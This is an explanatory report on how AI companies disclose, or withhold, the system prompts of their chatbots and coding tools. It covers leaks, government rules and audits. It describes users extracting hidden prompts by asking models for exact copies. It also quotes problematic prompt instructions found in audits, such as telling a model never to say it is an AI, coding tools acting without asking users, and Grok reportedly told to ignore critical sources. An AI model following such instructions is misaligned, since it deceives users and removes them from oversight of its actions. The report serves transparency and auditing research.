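Breunig wanted to see the data behind this deletion. He thought that at best the paragraph had made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and at worst it had reduced how much people used the product. His account of hot fixes suggests a third possibility, that Anthropic had trained the behaviour into the new model and no longer needed the instruction. The difference matters a great deal for a company that earns money from use, but the diff is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, outsiders would have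 to talk to both models at length and compare how often each encourages lonely users to continue the conversation.

The passage on abusive users is harder to interpret. Willison (2025) recorded an early version in November 2025, in which Anthropic told Opus 4.5 that it need not apologise to people who insult it and could insist on kindness. By June 2026, Fable 5's prompt also allowed Claude to give an abusive user a single warning and then close the chat with a tool called end_conversation. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to become submissive towards abusive users but doesn't mention the warning or the tool.

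When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, the model described a procedure for using it. It said that if abuse persisted, it would try several times to redirect the conversation, then warn the user that the chat might end, and only then end it. It could also close a chat at the user's request, after checking that the user understood this was permanent. The model attributed these rules to "a different layer", a series of blocks for particular tools and features that follow the core prompt and that Anthropic does not publish. Someone who had only the diff would probably conclude that Anthropic no longer wanted Claude to end abusive conversations. Luna's summary for Willison's changelog came close to saying this, describing the new wording as a replacement for the earlier procedure.

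If that is right, Anthropic never removed the procedure. Anthropic may have lengthened it, since Fable 5's prompt called for only one warning. Or the longer version may have been in the unpublished block all along, and Anthropic only deleted a summary that didn't match it.

The evidence for the block, however, is the model's own output, and a model can make up instructions. Willison asked about the tool, so Fable 5.1 could have invented a sensible procedure to match the tool's name. One reason to believe the output is that Fable 5's published prompt referred to the tool without explaining how to call it, so a description must already have existed elsewhere. If Fable 5.1 ended an abusive chat in a test, that would show it still has the tool. Confirming the wording of the rules would require several people to extract the same text in separate conversations.

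### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic now acknowledges part of what its published prompts leave out. An earlier version of its index, *System prompts*, did not mention any unpublished versions of the core prompt. In a newer version of the index, the company says it publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, and that this version applies only to some of the chats without web search. Chats with search, and some others, use unpublished versions, and Anthropic does not say why they are unpublished.

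These other versions can differ in ways that users would notice. The published Fable prompts instruct Claude to answer questions about current events from memory, warn that the information may be out of date, and suggest web search. An anonymous comparison of leaked prompts, Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, contains a rule that Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world. The leaked rule may not be genuine, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that chats with search use a different prompt.

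Anthropic's published prompts leave out search instructions, which matter to anyone checking for bias. Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was reportedly a search instruction, and a similar line for Claude would not appear on Anthropic's pages. Nobody appears to have found one in the leaked versions of Claude's prompts.

Anthropic also omits the tool descriptions from its published prompts. In April 2026 Willison asked Claude for an exact copy of them and got a list of 23 tools, including web search, file editing, weather, sports results, maps and recipes. The year before, he had found leaked tool prompts useful as an "unofficial manual" for features Anthropic had not fully documented. Most of this material is technical, but some of the unpublished blocks contain policy.

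One example is a rule about sensitive financial information that Breunig found in a leaked copy of Fable 5.1's full prompt. The rule treats salaries, debts and account balances as sensitive, but lets Claude store rent and loan payments and the name of the user's bank. Anthropic's page omits this rule but includes one about Claude's use of the word "honestly", which many users would care about less.

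Anthropic also inserts messages during conversations. In the core prompt, it explains that it may send Claude a reminder or warning when a classifier, a program that screens the conversation, detects something or when some other condition is met. It names six of these messages: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. It describes only the last, which it adds to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions in a long chat. Anthropic promises that reminders will never reduce Claude's restrictions, but it does not publish the text of any of them on the prompt pages.

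Anthropic also does not publish the system prompts of Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, which does office work on a user's computer. Willison praised the archive but regretted both omissions. These products can change a user's files, so their instructions may matter more than those that set the tone of a chat. The archive does not cover software that other companies build through the API either.

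Leaks give a rough idea of how much the published prompts leave out. The published prompt for Fable 5 has about 22,000 characters. 凤凰网 put the leaked one at about 120,000, which would mean Anthropic published a little under a fifth of it. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes the leaked text as the whole product prompt, including instructions for memory, tools and artifacts (the documents and small apps that Claude makes for users).

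The reported gap is far larger for Fable 5.2. According to 凤凰网, the leaked text has 953,659 characters and the published one 31,881, a ratio of about 30 to 1. But this ratio exaggerates how much of the chat app's prompt is unpublished, because the leaked text reportedly came from Claude Code. About 330,000 characters describe 128 tools, and another 428,000 are manuals for 44 "skills", or particular kinds of task. The remaining 196,000 or so cover behaviour, memory and safety, and are roughly six times the length of the published prompt. Even this comparison is imperfect because the two texts come from different products, and all the counts depend on the leaks being genuine and complete.

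The passages that Breunig took from leaked copies, on bullet points, self-harm, over-reliance and the word "honestly", match Anthropic's published pages word for word. Someone faking a leak could have copied those passages from the website, so the match is little evidence that the rest of the leaked text is real. But the match and Willison's axolotl together make it likely that Claude really receives the core prompt Anthropic publishes. Outsiders could not say the same of Grok's repository in July 2025.

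## How far other companies and governments have taken up the practice

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and xAI were still the only large AI developers with public pages of their chatbots' system prompts. The most systematic record is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. One of its 37 indicators is "System Prompt Transparency". In July 2025, the institute found that two of the seven companies it assessed published their prompts. It added Alibaba Cloud that December and Mistral in July 2026, bringing the total to nine, but the number that published their prompts stayed at two.

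In the first of these editions, the institute noted that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.ai) released their models' weights, so anyone hosting them could write the system prompt. None of the three disclosed the prompt of its own hosted service. The table gives the institute's findings for all nine companies, based on evidence it collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Chatbot's system prompt | Detailed model specification | EU Code of Practice |
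|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published since August 2024 | Published | Signed |
| xAI | Published, last updated December 2025 | None | Signed the safety chapter only |
| OpenAI | Not published | Published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | None | Signed |
| Meta | Not published | Promised | Declined |
| Mistral | Not published | None | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Not published | None | No public position |

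Only Anthropic publishes both documents that the AI Futures Project asked for, its system prompts and a description of the values it tries to train into its models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec of about 28,000 words, but it would not reveal an overnight edit to ChatGPT's system prompt. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but these don't show what values it tries to train into the model.

OpenAI does not guard its prompts very closely, however. In July 2025 it launched study mode, a ChatGPT feature for learners, and said it had written the underlying instructions with teachers, but it didn't post them. Willison asked ChatGPT for an exact copy in several ways and got the same text each time, including a rule against doing users' homework for them. That consistency is good evidence that the text was real.

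### Grok's repository after July 2025

xAI had promised in May 2025 to post Grok's prompts on GitHub. In December, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with regularly releasing "the full text" of the prompts used across its Grok products. It listed prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, the @grok bot and a feature that explains posts on X. It also listed the text that xAI inserts when developers use Grok through the API.

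"Full text" overstated what the repository contained, since Willison had found in July that it was missing a line xAI blamed for the MechaHitler posts. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of leaked prompts, cites another case from August 2025, when exposed prompts showed that xAI had written a "crazy conspiracist" persona for Grok, which was to believe that a secret global cabal controls the world. The institute's list of the repository's contents includes no persona prompts. Its indicator records whether a company posts prompts but does not appear to test whether they match the live product.

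xAI then stopped updating its published prompts. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks activity on GitHub, listed the last change as six months earlier. The Future of Life Institute dated the last change to December 2025, directly below a sentence that still described xAI as regularly releasing its prompts.

The old page is probably no longer accurate. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces edits that xAI made to the @grok prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. Given how often it made edits then, xAI probably did not leave every prompt unchanged for half a year. The institute's list also stops at Grok 4, while Lin and colleagues analysed a Grok 4.2 prompt that they took from collections of leaked and disclosed text.

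In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He gave no reason for leaving out xAI, but he had followed its repository closely the year before, so he had probably stopped counting it. The institute and Willison disagree about whether a neglected repository counts as publication. Willison's count is more useful to anyone who wants to know Grok's current instructions.

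### Coding tools and the API

Several companies are much more open about their coding tools, which run on a developer's own computer and let a model read and edit files there. OpenAI's tool, Codex, is open source, so its prompts are public. In April 2026 Willison quoted a line from its instructions for GPT-5.5: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Mistral released its tool, Vibe, under an open-source licence in December 2025, with the main prompts in separate, readable files.

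Unlike its competitors, Anthropic keeps its coding tool, Claude Code, closed source, though Willison intercepted a copy of its prompt in October 2025. A company gains little by hiding a prompt that a program on the customer's own machine sends out, which may be part of why competitors don't hide theirs.

xAI opened its coding tool, Grok Build, in July 2026, again after a scandal. Users had discovered that running the tool in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. One of them had watched it send private keys, a password database and family photos. xAI disabled the uploads, promised to delete the data and released the code, presumably to regain trust, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, supposed. The release included the main system prompt and another for subagents, the helper models that take on parts of a job. xAI tells the subagents not to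 reveal their prompt, which anyone can now read on GitHub. It released everything in a single batch, so there were no earlier versions to compare.

Reading the system prompt would not have revealed the uploads, because ordinary program code carried them out. Willison found remnants of that code, now disabled, in the release. For a tool that can access a user's files, the source code is therefore at least as useful to an auditor as the prompt.

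Developers who use a model through an API may not be writing all of its instructions. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, though he had not supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French. OpenAI was evidently inserting its own text. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looked like that text, which set the default level of detail for answers at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the wording but thought it was probably accurate, and he asked OpenAI to document it. xAI had been more open about this, since its repository included the text it inserted for API users.

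### What companies must show governments

OpenAI and Google publish no prompts for their chatbots, but both have agreed to show system prompts to a regulator. They did so by signing the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which makers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 7.1 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report describes how they intend the model to behave, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. It also includes "the system prompt". The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

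Measure 7.1 does not specify which system prompt a company must provide. A company may offer the same model through a website, a phone app and an API, with different instructions in each. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits its safety chapter to providers of models "and not AI systems" (the products built on models), but a system prompt is normally part of a product.

In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that signatories must give the AI Office the prompts of all their own products that use the model, though not those of outside developers. Chan says the office needs them to judge whether a company's precautions suit the risks. Chan's example is Grok 4, whose chat prompt, unlike its API prompt, included an instruction to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain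 loaded political questions. A regulator who received only the chat prompt would wrongly think that a safeguard against manipulation applied everywhere.

Chan also suggests that the AI Office compare the prompts it receives with those outsiders have extracted, in case a company submits text it doesn't use. But this is one researcher's reading of an ambiguous clause, and a company could argue that a single prompt is enough. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 (the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so it can now settle the question.

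The United States government has approached system prompts as a buyer of language models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its examples of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which matches the Gemini episode of 2024. The order attributes these changes to the model's training, although the leaked text suggested that they came from Google's instructions to the model.

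The order bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, but they can keep it private and instead disclose specifications, evaluations "or other relevant documentation".

On 11 December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and "cards" that summarise matters such as training, risks and test scores. The system prompt is not on this list, and Neumann, Sargeant and Singh point out in *Prompt Governance?* (2026) that the cards don't usually include it either. An agency may ask for the prompt under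 an optional "enhanced" tier if its plans for the model call for more information, for instance because the public will use the model. That tier also covers instructions added by a reseller.

An agency that bought Grok with only the minimum documents would have no record of a prompt edit like the one made in May 2025. If an agency asks for the prompt, OMB's memo requires the vendor to show it to the agency but not to the public. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo also exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

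Few other governments have addressed system prompts. Neumann and colleagues searched several jurisdictions and found only eight relevant policy documents. In one, from December 2025, the British government tells public-sector teams to document the system prompts of their own AI projects. According to Lin and colleagues, a Shanghai court treated system prompts as evidence of a crime and sentenced two developers to prison after finding that they had written the prompts to get around the ethical limits of a companion app.

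### Confidential audits and public disclosure

Confidential disclosure has advantages over publication. A company can hand over the complete text, including tool descriptions, without helping attackers or competitors. A regulator can also demand missing parts and punish false answers, which readers of Anthropic's website cannot do. But officials see only the version the company files, and the company can change the prompt the same day. In July 2025, users and reporters were discussing Grok's new instructions within days, while an official relying on a report from the previous spring would not have known about them.

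Lin and colleagues propose a different confidential system, in which independent auditors would review prompts before launch and the public would learn only whether a product had passed. To show how such a review might work, they gathered prompts for 88 commercial products from six GitHub collections of leaked and disclosed text. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to pick out instructions that related to users' interests in eight categories, including privacy, truthfulness and manipulation, and to label each instruction protective or problematic. Six trained annotators screened the model's choices, and three experts decided the final labels, keeping "problematic" only if all three agreed.

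The result was 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. These figures do not match the abstract's total of 3,249 instructions. Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, 21 had protective instructions under all eight headings, and 34 (39%) had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt included the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Others included instructions for coding tools to carry out their plans without asking the user first. The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including an instruction never to suggest ending a conversation.

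The comparison between companies is less reliable. Anthropic did best, averaging 62 protective labels per product and almost no problematic ones. But a simple count favors long prompts, and Anthropic's own model made the first selection after the researchers had told it which company each prompt came from. The human reviewers may not have removed all of the resulting bias. The counts also provide little evidence that published prompts contain better instructions. GPT-5.2 Thinking, whose prompt OpenAI does not publish, had 83 protective labels, compared with 81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 for Grok 4.2.

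Lin and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the sample. Leaked prompts come disproportionately from products that are easy to extract from or popular with technical users, and the prompts that companies guard best may be the ones most in need of an audit. The 39% is therefore not an estimate for AI products in general. It is also uncertain whether all the texts are authentic and current. Only 50 of the 88 had a counterpart in another collection, and only 22 of those overlapped by more than 70%. Some differences don't mean that a text is fake or outdated. For example, one collection's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, while another's, which included the tool descriptions, had 237,000. Collections may also copy from each other, so even a close match doesn't independently confirm a text. Auditors with official access would avoid most of these problems, which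 is a good argument for the proposal.

In a survey reported in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues showed 109 people examples of real system prompts and asked what they wanted to know about them. Sixty-eight per cent definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when they sought medical or legal advice. The most popular form of disclosure was the full prompt, at only 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. People most often wanted the information when they first used a product, when the company updated it, or on demand in the settings.

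Most respondents also saw merit in the case for secrecy, with 73% accepting security risks as a valid objection to publication and 57% accepting the potential for misuse. Lin and colleagues cite the survey as showing that nearly 90% of users "demand greater transparency", which overstates the result because that group includes people who want it only sometimes. The participants were also unusually well informed, as only 12% had been entirely unaware of system prompts and 44% used AI at least daily. Asking for transparency in a survey takes no effort, and few people may read a prompt of 30,000 characters. Still, the answers suggest that a page in a developer's documentation serves only some of those who want to know. A short notice inside the app when the instructions change would reach more of them.

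Frequent changes to system prompts make every kind of audit harder, and models may not reliably follow the prompts. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about how well system prompts control a model. Some researchers reported that prompts made models safer or more consistent, while others found that models stopped following instructions in long conversations or followed lower-ranking ones. A prompt may therefore satisfy an official who reads it without producing the behaviour it describes, which Neumann and colleagues call a "compliance illusion".

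An investigator can test the model, but the results apply only to the prompt in use at the time. If a company edits its prompts often and keeps no public record, an investigator trying to explain an answer from last month may be unable to establish which instructions produced it. Neumann and colleagues recommend that companies keep documented versions of each prompt and that regulators ask for evidence of the model's behaviour as well as the prompt text. The EU Code doesn't require a version history or a new evaluation after an edit. OMB suggests only that agencies consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features. The dated archive of Claude's core prompts that Willison, a programmer, maintains in his own time comes closer to what an investigator would need.
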